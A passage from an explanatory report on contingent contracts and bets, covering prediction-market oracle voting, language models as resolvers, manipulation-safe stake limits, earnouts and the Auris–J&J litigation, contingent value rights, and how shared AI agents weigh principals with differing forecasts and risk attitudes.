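UMA does not meet this condition even when enough tokens are at stake, because it treats the winning vote as correct by definition, so a dishonest majority keeps its tokens. The main deterrent is that a scandal might reduce the token's price, but that loss may be much smaller than the gain from a particular market. Liu and colleagues also found that in 24 of 3,029 disputed markets, the possible gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. They measured the gain by the value of all open positions, so the true count may be lower.

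A few holders have most of the votes. The five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the largest 13 more than 65%, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets. Voters have also often bet on the questions they judge, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of blockchain data reported by Chepkova (2026) in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*.

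A March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April drew about $7 million in trading. No qualifying agreement existed, but UMA's voters settled the market as "Yes". CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* cites a report that one holder used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the votes. That is well short of 65%, so other voters must have supported the same answer. A possible explanation, given in *SoK*, is that voters who see a large holder back a false answer early may be afraid to vote for the truth. A lopsided vote, such as the 98.6% in the Strategy case, is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is right.

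A secret ballot would make it harder for voters to follow a large token holder. *SoK* also supports appeals to progressively larger panels, with higher fees at each stage, so that capturing the result becomes more expensive only when a dispute persists. Liu and colleagues propose keeping the token vote but letting anyone who posts a bond appeal to a trusted reviewer. The market would still pay out according to the vote, but the reviewer could confiscate the tokens of people who voted for a false answer and use them to compensate traders.

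Voters also need a reason to check the evidence. In simulations where checking costs each voter an average of $1, Liu and colleagues estimate that a reward of about $120 or less would attract enough voters in 99% of the markets that could be made safe. One forfeited $750 bond would cover that reward. Their design assumes that the reviewer is honest and that each question has one correct answer, so it would not have settled the dispute over Zelenskyy's clothes.

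### Language models as oracles

A language model could read the evidence more cheaply than a panel of voters. Kota tested three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions that already had official answers, and gave each model the same search results. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. Combining the three models' separate answers, weighted by their confidence, raised this only to 83.4%, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some models switched from correct answers to wrong ones that other models had given confidently.

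The models did much better on the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, answering 97.9% of them correctly. Kota therefore recommends settling such questions automatically and sending the rest to people. An error rate of about 2% would still be high for a contract worth millions, unless the loser could appeal.

Wen and colleagues gave five models the harder task of judging 259 disputed Polymarket questions, using only information from before UMA's decision. The best model agreed with UMA 89.6% of the time. A model that reproduced a mistaken vote would count as correct, so this figure measures agreement rather than accuracy. The models were poor at predicting from a market's rules whether a dispute would arise. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that reads a draft contract may therefore miss many future disputes. Both studies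 used models weaker than the best available in late 2026, so current models may do better.

### The largest safe stake

Honest reporting does not prevent manipulation if a party can change the event itself. A party gains from doing so when the payment at stake exceeds the cost.

Suppose Vera owns a shop and may open a second one next year. She will learn whether demand is high or low before she decides, but nobody else can verify it. Her profits would be:

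| | Demand is high | Demand is low |
|---|---|---|
| She opens a second shop | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| She keeps one shop | $70,000 | $60,000 |

Vera puts the chance of high demand at 70%, and Tom puts it at 40%. They cannot bet on demand, but they can bet on whether she opens the shop, which anyone can see. Tom agrees to pay her $9,000 if she opens it, and she agrees to pay him $11,000 if she does not. If she chooses the more profitable option at each level of demand, each expects to gain $3,000.

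Vera's stake is the difference between what the bet pays her if the shop opens and what it pays her if it doesn't, which is $20,000. This is the largest safe stake. If demand is low, opening the shop would bring her $20,000 more from the bet but cost her $20,000 in profit, so she would gain nothing. With any larger stake, she would open the shop even if demand was low, so Tom would always lose and should refuse the bet.

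If Vera were the pessimist, she would bet against opening the shop. To win dishonestly she would have to stay small when demand was high, which would cost her $30,000, so the largest safe stake would be $30,000.

In the drug company sale, a buyer who controls the application can make it fail, for example by withdrawing a drug that regulators would have approved. This lowers the company's value to the buyer by $80 million, so the gap between the two prices should not exceed $80 million. At prices of $115 million and $15 million, the buyer would save $100 million by withdrawing the drug and lose only $80 million in value.

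In *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2007) derive this limit for one party who takes an action and another who bets on it. The limit explains why even risk-neutral people with very different forecasts would not bet unlimited amounts. Eliaz and Spiegler mainly ask whether the parties can reach the largest safe bet when neither knows the other's forecast, which gives each a reason to misstate their own to get better terms.

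They find that this is easiest when manipulation costs the same in both states. A suitable procedure then works for any distribution of the parties' forecasts. It works for fewer distributions as the costs become more uneven, and for none if manipulation is free in one state. When the costs are equal, each party might end up on either side of the bet, so exaggerating in one direction can backfire. But if the costs are very uneven, one party is mainly a seller and has a clear reason to overstate the price.

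When manipulation would cost the same in either state, Eliaz and Spiegler suggest a sealed-bid auction. Suppose it would cost Vera $20,000. She and Tom each bid for the right to receive $20,000 from the other if she opens the shop, and they split the winning bid equally. If each thinks the other's forecast is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, Vera should bid about $18,700 and Tom about $10,700. Vera wins and pays Tom half her bid, about $9,300. By their own forecasts, she expects to gain about $4,700 and he expects to gain about $1,300.

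Sometimes both parties can affect the result. *Bargaining over bets* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2009) gives the example of two colleagues who can finish a project only if both work hard, and who bet on whether they will finish it. If failure would bring one of them $6,000 from the bet but cost that person only $5,000 in other benefits, that person will slack and the project will fail. The largest safe stake depends on what the person who bet on failure would lose by slacking.

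### Outsiders and insiders in open markets

Anyone can bet in a public market, including people who can influence the event. Polymarket offers five-minute contracts on the price of bitcoin. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that some traders pushed the price of bitcoin in the final seconds to win these contracts. The price returned to normal within ten seconds. In the periods where the effect was concentrated, sides that the market gave more than a 90% chance of winning lost about a third of the time, compared with 1% otherwise. The manipulation transferred about $8.2 million over two months, mostly from retail traders.

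In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contracts on the average price over 60 seconds, so briefly pushing the price had much less effect. The profit of the wallets that had gained from manipulation fell from $3,168 each time to $6.

Insiders may be able to profit from a bet just by knowing the outcome in advance, without influencing it. On 23 April 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, over bets on whether Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* alleges that he made more than $400,000 by using classified information about the operation to capture Maduro. Prosecutors say he opened a Polymarket account around 26 December and had helped plan and carry out the operation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Soldier Charged With Using Classified Data to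 Bet on Maduro* (2026). The charges concern his use of information, but someone in his position might also be able to affect whether or when an event happens. Rules that bar such people from betting address both the misuse of information and the manipulation of outcomes.

### When nobody can collect

Polymarket holds the money behind each claim until the market settles, so winners do not have to trust the losers to pay. In a private bet, a third party can hold the money. Neither arrangement helps with a bet on human extinction, because nobody would be alive to spend the winnings.

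The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, solved this problem by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky $100 at the start (full terms in Caplan 2017). If AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. If either man dies before then, his heirs take his place, though Yudkowsky's heir has to pay only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

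The bet is also a loan. Doubling $100 in 13 years requires a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan called the deal mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below that level. If both men could borrow and save at 2% after inflation, the bet would favour Yudkowsky only if the chance of the world ending was above about 35%. At 5.5%, it would favour him however small that chance was.

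The bet is therefore weak evidence of Yudkowsky's forecast. He also wrote that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. Caplan had won all his public bets, and Yudkowsky hoped to exploit that record by having him bet on the world's survival.

Paying the pessimist first makes Caplan the one who has to trust the other side, since he is not repaid until 2030. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. Locking the money away as security would defeat the purpose of paying early, because the pessimist could not spend it before the world's expected end. A house would be better security, because its owner can live in it until the debt is due.

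*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet on the same terms, with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. He would double his money in less than four years, so at 2% interest the bet favours Colburn only if the chance of disaster is above about 46%. Further problems arise over whether AI systems can trust people to keep promises about future payment.

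### Measurable events and what the parties care about

The event that is easiest to verify may not be the one that matters most. In the drought example, Vera has $100 in a wet season and $25 in a dry one. With full insurance at a fair price, she would pay $37.50 in a wet season and receive $37.50 in a dry one, an arrangement worth $6.25 to her. Suppose she and Tom base this contract on a distant rain gauge that neither can influence but that misreads one season in ten. If the gauge recorded a dry season as wet, she would owe $12.50 more than she had.

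A contract that transfers $20 is close to the best available and is worth about $3.10 to her. The gauge's errors therefore cost her about half of the possible gain. Basing payments on her harvest would avoid those errors but give her less reason to look after the crop.

People who bet on the effects of AI face the same choice. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet agreed on 15–16 August 2026 between three people who think very fast growth is possible and two who doubt it. The first group wins $240,000 if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, and otherwise loses $60,000. The parties measure growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession does not count. But GDP may be a poor measure of how far AI has changed people's lives.

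Yudkowsky cares about whether humanity keeps the resources of the wider universe, but that would be hard to establish in a dispute over $200. He and Caplan therefore agreed that Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. This is easy to check, but Yudkowsky would lose even if an AI had seized control of everything and left a few people alive there. If no humans remain on the surface and the outcome is still unclear, a third party will decide, mainly by what has happened to the resources of the wider universe.

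Caplan made the opposite choice in a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky receives $5,000 if AI-era changes in the world economy pass certain thresholds by the end of 2044. The terms refer to economic output as properly understood rather than official figures, and Caplan himself judges whether it is plausible that a threshold was met. This keeps the bet close to what the two men disagree about, but Karnofsky has to trust Caplan to rule against himself.

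## Earnouts in company sales

An earnout is the part of a company's price that the buyer pays later, and only if the business meets agreed targets. Thousands of sales have included one, and they are the largest body of field evidence on contingent contracts. As in the drug company example, the usual reason for an earnout is that the seller expects more from the business than the buyer does. But the buyer normally runs the business after the sale, so it has some control over whether the targets are met.

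### How an earnout is built

Suppose a software company sells for $30 million at closing plus an earnout of up to $10 million. The buyer will pay 50 cents for each dollar of revenue above $20 million in the first two years (the measurement period), in one payment after the second year. The payment reaches its cap at revenue of $40 million.

The choice of target affects who can influence the payment. A buyer can reduce reported profit by charging head-office costs to the business, but reported revenue is harder to reduce. If the sellers still manage the company, however, they may try to meet a revenue target by winning customers with unprofitable discounts.

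The payment formula also affects how much the buyer can save by delaying sales. Suppose the contract instead paid the whole $10 million if revenue reached $40 million, and nothing otherwise. If revenue was on track to reach $40.1 million, the buyer could save $10 million by postponing a $200,000 order until after the period ended. Under the sliding formula, the same delay would save it $50,000.

Sellers therefore ask for a promise of effort. In *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, the Delaware judge Lori Will (2024) describes the range of terms. At one end, the buyer may run the business as it likes, within the limits of good faith. A typical middle term forbids the buyer from acting for the purpose of avoiding the earnout. Sellers with more bargaining power get the buyer to commit to working towards the targets.

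Lawyers rank "best efforts" above "reasonable efforts" and "good faith efforts", but Delaware courts have treated many of these phrases as largely interchangeable. The standard used to judge the buyer's efforts may matter more. An outward-facing clause compares them with the efforts of other companies in the industry, while an inward-facing clause compares them with the buyer's own usual practice, which often suits the buyer.

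### How common and how large earnouts are

The most detailed figures come from SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents selling shareholders after a sale and handles payments between the parties. Its *2026 M&A Deal Terms Study* (Wallen, 2026) covers more than 2,300 sales of private companies between 2020 and 2025, worth $569 billion in total. SRS Acquiom worked on all of these sales, so they are not a random sample, and the firm has a commercial interest in persuading sellers that earnouts need expert handling.

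SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) gives the share of deals with an earnout:

| Type of deal | 2014–2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All deals outside life sciences | 17% | 24% |
| Biotechnology and drug companies | 72% | 78% |
| Healthcare services | 26% | 37% |
| Technology | 14% | 22% |
| Worth $50 million or less, outside life sciences | 23% | 30% |
| Worth more than $750 million, outside life sciences | 5% | 6% |

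The share of deals with earnouts outside life sciences varies considerably from year to year, reaching 33% in 2023 and falling to 22% in 2024. The *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* from the law firm Seyfarth (2026) reports earnouts in 19% of mid-sized deals, up from 13% a year earlier. Private equity and venture capital funds are also accepting more earnouts. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2025), funds sold companies worth $51.32 billion in deals with earnouts in the year to October 2025, more than in any full year since at least 2018. That figure is the value of the deals, not of the earnouts.

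The median earnout in 2025 could add 34% to the payment at closing, according to Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026), which summarises SRS Acquiom's study. In deals worth $50 million or less, the median was close to 60%. Measurement periods are short, with 23% lasting a year or less, 38% one to two years, and 20% two to three.

### How much of the money sellers receive

Sellers collect only about a fifth of what earnouts could pay. SRS Acquiom reports the results for two groups of deals:

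| | Outside life sciences | Life sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100 deals closed from 2021 to mid-2024 | Nearly 350 deals closed since 2008 |
| How often sellers received something | 59% of deals | 22% of milestones due |
| Share of the maximum amount paid | 21% | 19% |

When an earnout outside life sciences pays anything, it pays about half the maximum, according to SRS Acquiom's *2025 Claims Info Sheet* (2025). If 59% of deals paid half, and all the earnouts were the same size, sellers would have received about 30% of the total possible payout. They received 21%, so the larger earnouts probably paid a smaller share of their maximum.

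The 21% comes from only 100 deals and counts money paid to date. Some of those earnouts may still have been running, in which case the final figure will be higher. The life sciences figures leave out milestones that are not yet due, so they do not have this problem.

Sellers may have expected much less than the maximum earnout, which they receive only if everything goes well, so a low payout does not by itself mean that they made a mistake. But a seller who gave up a dollar of guaranteed money for each dollar of a typical earnout would have made a very bad trade. At a 21% payout, a $10 million earnout is worth about $2.1 million on average, before any allowance for delay or risk.

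### Why buyers and sellers use them

Disagreement about the future is only one possible reason for an earnout. A seller who knows more than the buyer may accept one to show confidence in the business. A buyer may also use one to keep the company's managers in place and give them a reason to work hard.

Kohers and Ang (2000), in *Earnouts in Mergers*, studied 938 deals from 1984 to 1996 and found evidence that earnouts both protected buyers against overpaying for companies that were hard to value and worked as a retention bonus. Most of the acquired companies' managers stayed beyond the earnout period. Cain, Denis and Denis (2011), in *Earnouts*, examined American contracts signed between 1994 and 2003. The earnout averaged about a third of the price, and the terms varied widely, in ways consistent with both uncertainty about the company's value and the need to motivate the people running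 it.

Since 2009, American accounting rules have required buyers to record what they expect an earnout to cost, which gave later studies better data. Cadman, Carrizosa and Faurel (2014) used these estimates and found evidence that earnouts bridge differences in valuation, protect buyers against sellers' private information, encourage effort and retain managers.

Uncertainty about value has the broadest support as an explanation for earnouts. It fits the studies, and it fits the fact that most drug developers sell with an earnout while few very large companies outside life sciences do. But uncertainty makes honest disagreement more likely and also gives sellers more room to hide what they know, so this pattern doesn't show which of the two leads to earnouts.

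The payouts are weak evidence for disagreement as the explanation. If sellers mostly accepted earnouts because they privately knew they would meet the targets, they would probably have collected more than a fifth of the money. Overconfident sellers could explain the low payout, but so could buyers who obstruct the targets or caps that nobody expected to reach. Retention probably matters most where the sellers are also the managers, and it explains little when the money goes to investors who never worked at the company.

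A better test would compare what each side believed when it signed. Those forecasts are usually confidential, but a lawsuit can bring them out.

### The sale of Auris Health

Auris Health, a start-up led by the robotic surgery pioneer Frederic Moll, had two robots. Monarch, which regulators had already cleared for some uses, could reach deep into the lungs to examine possible cancers. iPlatform, a six-armed robot for abdominal surgery, was still a prototype. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) was developing a rival to iPlatform called Verb, which was years behind schedule.

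Auris was not looking for a buyer, and its leaders feared that J&J would favour Verb. In January 2019, J&J offered $3 billion at closing and up to $2 billion later. Auris asked for $3.9 billion at closing and up to $3.5 billion later. In February, they signed a deal for $3.4 billion at closing and an earnout of up to $2.35 billion. The maximum earnout was 69% of the closing payment, twice the typical share.

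| Target | Deadline | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| iPlatform cleared for a first pair of abdominal operations | End of 2021 | $400 million |
| iPlatform cleared for four wider groups of operations | End of 2023 | $150 million each |
| Either robot cleared for a digestive tract procedure | End of 2023 | $150 million |
| Monarch cleared for urology | End of 2020 | $100 million |
| Monarch cleared for destroying diseased tissue | End of 2022 | $100 million |
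| J&J's robot sales reach $575 million | End of 2022 | $500 million |
| J&J's robot sales reach $1.65 billion | End of 2024 | $500 million |

Auris obtained unusually strong protection. J&J had to pursue the regulatory targets with the effort it usually gave a "priority medical device". It could not act to avoid the earnout, or even consider its cost when making decisions. Will cites Viarengo and colleagues (2018), who observe that sellers may accept an earnout when strong contractual protection makes them more confident of being paid.

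J&J took control of Auris when the sale closed in April 2019. Four days later, a J&J executive drafted a plan to compare iPlatform with Verb. J&J had capped its annual robotics budget at $500–600 million, and Auris's staff feared that it would keep only one robot. In the contest, named Project Manhattan, surgeons used both robots for seven procedures. Verb had been in development for years, whereas the iPlatform prototype was only months old. iPlatform's engineers stopped working towards the milestones and spent their time on temporary fixes to get the prototype through the contest.

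Both robots completed every procedure. J&J's managers preferred iPlatform and then decided to combine it with parts of Verb. More than 200 Verb employees joined the iPlatform team, and within a year every engineer in Auris's original clinical engineering group for iPlatform had left.

J&J's chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined robot appeared to be worth less than the two separate ones. The finance chief explained that the calculation still included every Auris milestone payment in full. Another executive later told Gorsky that the combined figure improved once he considered what would happen to the contingent payment. A delay that would have been purely harmful to Auris as an independent company therefore had a benefit for J&J.

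In April 2020, J&J reduced the recorded value of the iPlatform and sales milestones to zero, which added $983.6 million to its reported profit. It had shelved iPlatform by the end of 2021.

### What the courts decided

The former shareholders sued in October 2020 through their representative, Fortis Advisors. J&J argued that the contract let it pursue its wider robotics strategy and that iPlatform had failed for technical reasons. After a ten-day trial, Will ruled in September 2024 that J&J had not made the effort it had promised. She found that the technical problems were expected and solvable, and that J&J had seen the delays as a way to avoid paying. J&J's heavy spending did not fulfill that promise, because much of the money had gone to Verb and other projects.

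She rejected several of the shareholders' other claims. She found that most of J&J's promises during the negotiations, such as access to vast resources, were too vague to count as fraud, and that J&J had not breached its duties over Monarch. The Monarch ruling shows that a missed target does not prove obstruction, even when the buyer obstructed other targets.

The exception was the $100 million for destroying diseased tissue with Monarch. Gorsky had told Moll that this payment was so certain that J&J effectively considered it part of the upfront payment. The procedure relied on a J&J catheter. J&J knew that a patient in a study of the catheter had died and that regulators were investigating the study, but it did not tell Auris until after the sale. J&J used this private information to replace a guaranteed payment with a doubtful one, whereas discussions of adverse selection in company sales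 usually assume that the seller has the private information.

To set damages, Will had to decide how likely Auris would have been to meet the targets if J&J had kept its word. She averaged the probabilities each side had used in its valuation before the sale. According to Fierce Biotech's *J&J ordered to pay $1B over fallout from Auris robotic surgery deal*, this gave $300 million for the first iPlatform milestone and $120 million for each of the five $150 million milestones. She also awarded about $61 million for the fraud. With interest, the total exceeded $1 billion.

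These awards imply that the two sides' average probability of success was 75% for the first milestone and 80% for the five others. Even if Auris was certain of success, J&J must have put the chances at 50% or more for the first and 60% or more for the others. Both sides' models gave the Monarch tissue milestone an 85% chance. The parties may have disagreed more about sales, and J&J's model may have overstated the chances because its executives used it to win the board's approval. But the regulatory part of this earnout seems to have done more to shift risk to Auris's shareholders than to bridge a difference in beliefs. The shareholders accepted that risk partly because they trusted J&J's promise of effort.

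J&J appealed, and on 12 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the decision but reversed one part (LeGrow, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*). The contract required approval through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In 2019, regulators decided that iPlatform needed to get its first approval through a different route for novel devices. Will had ruled that J&J owed a similar effort on the new route because the parties had not foreseen the change. The Supreme Court held that they could have foreseen it, and that the contract left the risk with Auris's shareholders.

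That removed the award for the first milestone, so a few words about the type of approval lost the sellers $300 million before interest (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*). The awards for the later milestones survived because iPlatform, once approved, could have served as the existing device for its own 510(k) applications. According to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers, the final judgment was about $811 million, the largest earnout award in Delaware's history.

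### Why damages may not deter a buyer

Awards based on probabilities compensate sellers for what they could reasonably have expected, but they give a buyer only a weak reason to keep its promise. If a $150 million milestone has an 80% chance of success, a buyer that makes the promised effort expects to pay $120 million, plus the cost of the work. If it breaks the promise, it owes the same $120 million plus interest, but only if the sellers sue and win. If it thinks there is a 60% chance of that, breaking the promise costs it $72 million on average, before interest, legal fees and any damage to its reputation.

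The sellers also have to finance the case. Will refused to make J&J pay Fortis's legal fees, and the shareholders waited more than five years from filing the suit to the final judgment. Few sellers of a $20 million company could afford to do the same over a $5 million earnout. When an earnout pays anything, the median payment is 43% of the maximum in deals with $50 million or less up front, compared with 67% in larger ones. This gap is consistent with small sellers being less able to afford a lawsuit, but it could also arise because small companies miss their targets more often.

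### Contingent value rights

Public companies have too many shareholders to negotiate with individually, so buyers sometimes give each of them a contingent value right, a security that pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens by a deadline. Buyers used many more of these in 2025, particularly when buying life sciences companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025*.

The best-known example is Bristol Myers Squibb's purchase of the drug company Celgene in 2019. For each share, Celgene's shareholders received a right to $9 in cash if American regulators approved three drugs on time. Two were approved on time. The third, a cancer treatment called liso-cel, had a deadline of 31 December 2020. Pandemic travel restrictions delayed a factory inspection, and regulators approved the drug on 5 February 2021, 36 days late. The holders of the rights received nothing, and Bristol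 Myers Squibb kept about $6.4 billion. The holders' trustee sued, accusing the company of stalling, which it denied.

Two features made this right riskier than it may have looked. It paid only if all three approvals arrived on time, so if each had an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance of payment was only 73%. It also paid all or nothing, so missing the deadline at the end of 2020 by even one day would cost the holders $6.4 billion and save the buyer the same amount. If the payment had instead fallen by 5 cents for each day of delay, the holders would have received $7.20 per share, and a court would not have had to decide whether the buyer could have worked 36 days faster.

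## AI agents whose forecasts or principals differ

The principals of a shared AI system, the people or organisations it acts for, may disagree about the future as a buyer and a seller do. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the examples of a couple who buy a household robot and two nations that consider deploying an extremely powerful AI together. If they cannot agree on what the machine should do, each may prefer its own, which for the nations could mean an arms race. Principals who disagree can write their bets into the rules of a shared machine, or they can send separate agents to bargain with each other.

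### One machine that serves two principals

If the principals who share a machine hold the same beliefs, the machine should give each of them a fixed weight and maximise the weighted total of their expected utilities. John Harsanyi proved that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a total in this case. Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that this method fails when the principals' beliefs differ.

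In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake, 30 from all of it and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but the robot can give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split.

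No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice has between one-third and two-thirds of the weight, the robot always splits the cake. If she has more, it gives her the whole cake whatever its colour, and if she has less, it gives the whole cake to Bob. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, the robot is indifferent between two of these choices, but one principal still expects no more than 20.

Critch and Russell's theorem says that a Pareto-optimal machine has to change the weights as it learns:

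new weight = starting weight × probability the principal gave to what the machine has observed

The machine then chooses the action with the highest weighted total, using each principal's own beliefs to calculate that principal's expected utility. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the combined weight, so she gets the whole cake.

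A smaller disagreement would not lead to a bet. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the robot would give Alice 60% of the weight when the cake was red, and would still split it. Both principals would prefer the split, because each would expect only 0.6 × 30 = 18 from the bet, less than the value of half a cake. The second half of a cake is worth less to them than the first, which discourages betting as caution does.

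The proof takes three steps:

1. The machine can choose at random between policies. It follows that any Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted total of Alice's expected utility by her beliefs and Bob's by his, as calculated before the machine observes anything.
2. A single planner could face the same problem. With a probability equal to Alice's weight, this planner is in a world that works as Alice believes and rewards what she values. Otherwise, it is in Bob's world.
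3. A planner who sees a red cake should think Alice's world nine times as likely, relative to Bob's, as before. The weights therefore change in the same way as probabilities do when evidence arrives.

If the principals hold the same beliefs, they agree on the probability of every observation. The ratio of their weights therefore never changes, and Harsanyi's rule applies.

The effect compounds when a machine makes many decisions. Suppose Vera and Tom share a machine and start with equal weights. Vera puts the chance of rain at 60% every day, Tom puts it at 40%, and neither revises that forecast. Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of Vera's weight to Tom's by 1.5, and each dry day divides it by 1.5. After 7 rainy days out of 10, Vera has about 84% of the weight. After 60 rainy days out of 100, Tom has 0.03%, so he has almost no influence even on decisions unrelated to the weather. Similarly,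 the mistaken person in Blume and colleagues' model of repeated betting loses almost everything.

### What the principals have to accept

The theorem assumes that the principals' priors are common knowledge. When Alice hears that Bob is 90% sure of green, she may suspect that he has seen the cake. Critch and Russell therefore apply the theorem only to principals who still disagree after taking each other's opinions into account. They don't settle how principals would reach that point, but suggest that one might share information in return for a larger weight.

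The principal who loses the bet must also let the robot keep following the contract. If the cake is green, Alice gets nothing and has a strong reason to reprogram the robot. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the principals are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled, and that real principals usually keep some control over their agents.

A smaller bet may be easier to honour. Suppose the loser will cooperate only if they still expect a utility of at least 10. The robot could toss a coin to decide whether to split the cake or give it all to the winner. The loser then expects 10 and the winner 25, so before seeing the cake each principal expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5. That is less than the 27 they would expect from the full bet, but more than the 20 they would get from always splitting the cake.

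A more basic objection is that the theorem describes policies that are Pareto-optimal by each principal's own beliefs, which may be the wrong goal. The cake bet, for example, fails the no-betting test. Alice prefers it to an equal split only if she thinks the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Bob only if he thinks it is below one-third, so no single probability would make both prefer it. Their utilities add up to 30 under the bet, whatever the colour, and to 40 if they share the cake equally.

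Critch and Russell defend such policies partly because they make shared machines more attractive. Whether that helps the principals depends on what they would do otherwise. If an arms race would leave two nations with a utility of 5 each, the cake bet would be better for both at any shared probability of red between one-sixth and five-sixths. But if Alice and Bob could each get 22 from a small cake of their own, they would be tempted to share a robot for the sake of the bet, which would reduce their combined utility from 44 to 30.

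### Where separate agents get their differences

Two agents that bargain for different principals may disagree because they have different data. If they are copies of one model, their disagreement disappears once they compare evidence, as it does for the two people in Aumann's coin example, and they have nothing left to bet on. If their principals forbid them to share data, each agent should still treat the other's offer as evidence, as the no-trade theorem implies.

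Even copies of one model may not have exactly the same prior. A model's answers can vary with the wording of a question or by chance, so two copies with the same information may still disagree. They have no more reason to bet on such a disagreement than on a coin toss. There seems to be a lack of direct evidence on how much copies' forecasts differ.

Models trained differently may have different priors, so both sides could still expect to gain from a bet after sharing all their evidence. The models may disagree less than one would expect from their number, since the three that Kota tested as oracles tended to make the same mistakes.

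AI agents with identical forecasts can still create a joint gain if their principals' instructions differ. Suppose a shop with a risk tolerance of $20,000 faces a risk with a standard deviation of $20,000, and an insurer has a risk tolerance of $200,000. Their agents are copies of one model and agree on every probability. Bearing the whole risk costs the shop $10,000. If the insurer takes ten-elevenths of it, the total cost to both falls to about $900, a gain of about $9,100.

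To find this gain, the agents need to know how cautious their principals are. If they assume that the shop and the insurer are equally cautious, they will split the risk in half, at a total cost of $2,750. If both agents are risk-neutral by default, they will see no benefit in moving the risk, and the shop will keep it.

### How cautious language models are

Estimates of a model's default risk aversion depend heavily on the method. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. All twelve were risk-averse, but to different degrees. By these estimates, the least risk-averse model would need about 1 extra percentage point of average return to switch from a portfolio with a 5% average return and a 10% standard deviation to one with a 20% standard deviation. The most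 risk-averse model would need about 4.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that many newer models are almost risk-neutral. They had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens of an imaginary currency and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. Because the sure amount rose one token at a time, a model that always chose the option with the higher average payoff would have a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49.

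These results may not conflict. Earlier models in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests were closer to risk-neutral when they could reason before answering or see all the sure amounts together, which suggests that they calculated the gamble's average value when the format made it easy. Buchanan and Foster's models had to answer immediately, and many were older. Some of the apparent caution may therefore come from failing to calculate that average.

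Calculating the average could also explain why newer models give steadier answers. Changes in wording, order or format hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash or xAI's Grok 4.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was less steady. Its certainty equivalent moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately, and by almost 1 token when the two options switched order.

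Buchanan and Foster found similar weaknesses. Most models ranked portfolios consistently, but they tended to favour one position on the list when two portfolios were identical. Adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly a model preferred one original over the other. These effects matter most when a model is nearly indifferent, as negotiators often are when settling the last details of a deal. A counterpart might then gain by choosing the order in which it lists its offers.

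Even models that give steady answers become more cautious as the stakes rise. Mikaelson and colleagues offered an even chance of half or one and a half times a given amount, which they varied from $10 to $10 million. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed roughly risk-neutral throughout, but four newer models did not:

| Model | Discount for risk at $10 | Discount for risk at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
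| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

At the highest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would take a sure $7.6 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. A person with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 would accept a sure $7.5 million instead of the same gamble if the prize were their entire wealth. A company that tested an agent only on small purchases could therefore misjudge how it would negotiate a merger.

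Some models also change their behaviour according to whom they are choosing for. These are the certainty equivalents for gambles worth 10 tokens on average:

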